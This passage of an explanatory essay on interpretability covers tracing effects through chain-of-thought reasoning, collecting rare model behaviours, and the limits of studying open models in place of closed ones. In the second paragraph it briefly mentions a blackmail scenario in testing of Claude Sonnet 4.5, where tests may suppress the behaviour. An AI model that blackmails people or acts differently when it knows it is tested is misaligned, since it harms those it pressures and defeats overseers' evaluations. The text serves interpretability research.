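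Long reasoning creates a similar difficulty, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) acknowledges that its patching covers only the last token and does not follow effects through the reasoning. To test whether an effect passes through the written text, researchers could patch an early activation and then force the model to write the same words as before. If the answer still changes, the effect does not depend on the written reasoning. If the answer changes only when the model can write freely, the text carries the effect, and researchers can study it by editing sentences. Even then, the important step might occur at any of thousands of tokens.

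Rare behavior is hard to trace because examples are hard to collect. If a model does something in one of 10,000 conversations, collecting 100 examples takes about a million conversations. If the behavior is rare only because it depends on the model sampling a word that always has a small probability, researchers can measure that word's logit without waiting for the model to choose it. If the behavior needs an unusual trigger, they have to find the trigger first. They can instead train a model to show the behavior often, but narrow training leaves traces that make the resulting model unusually easy to interpret. Tests may also suppress the behavior, as the blackmail scenario did in the final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

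Outsiders who want to trace a closed model have to look for the same mechanism in an open one, and the anchoring results are a reason for caution about such substitutes. The important connections started mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen but earlier in Llama. Assistant training also changed which connections mattered. When the team tested the base version of Qwen on low anchors, the base model's own 5 percent circuit recovered 92 percent of the effect, while the circuit from the assistant version recovered 29 percent.
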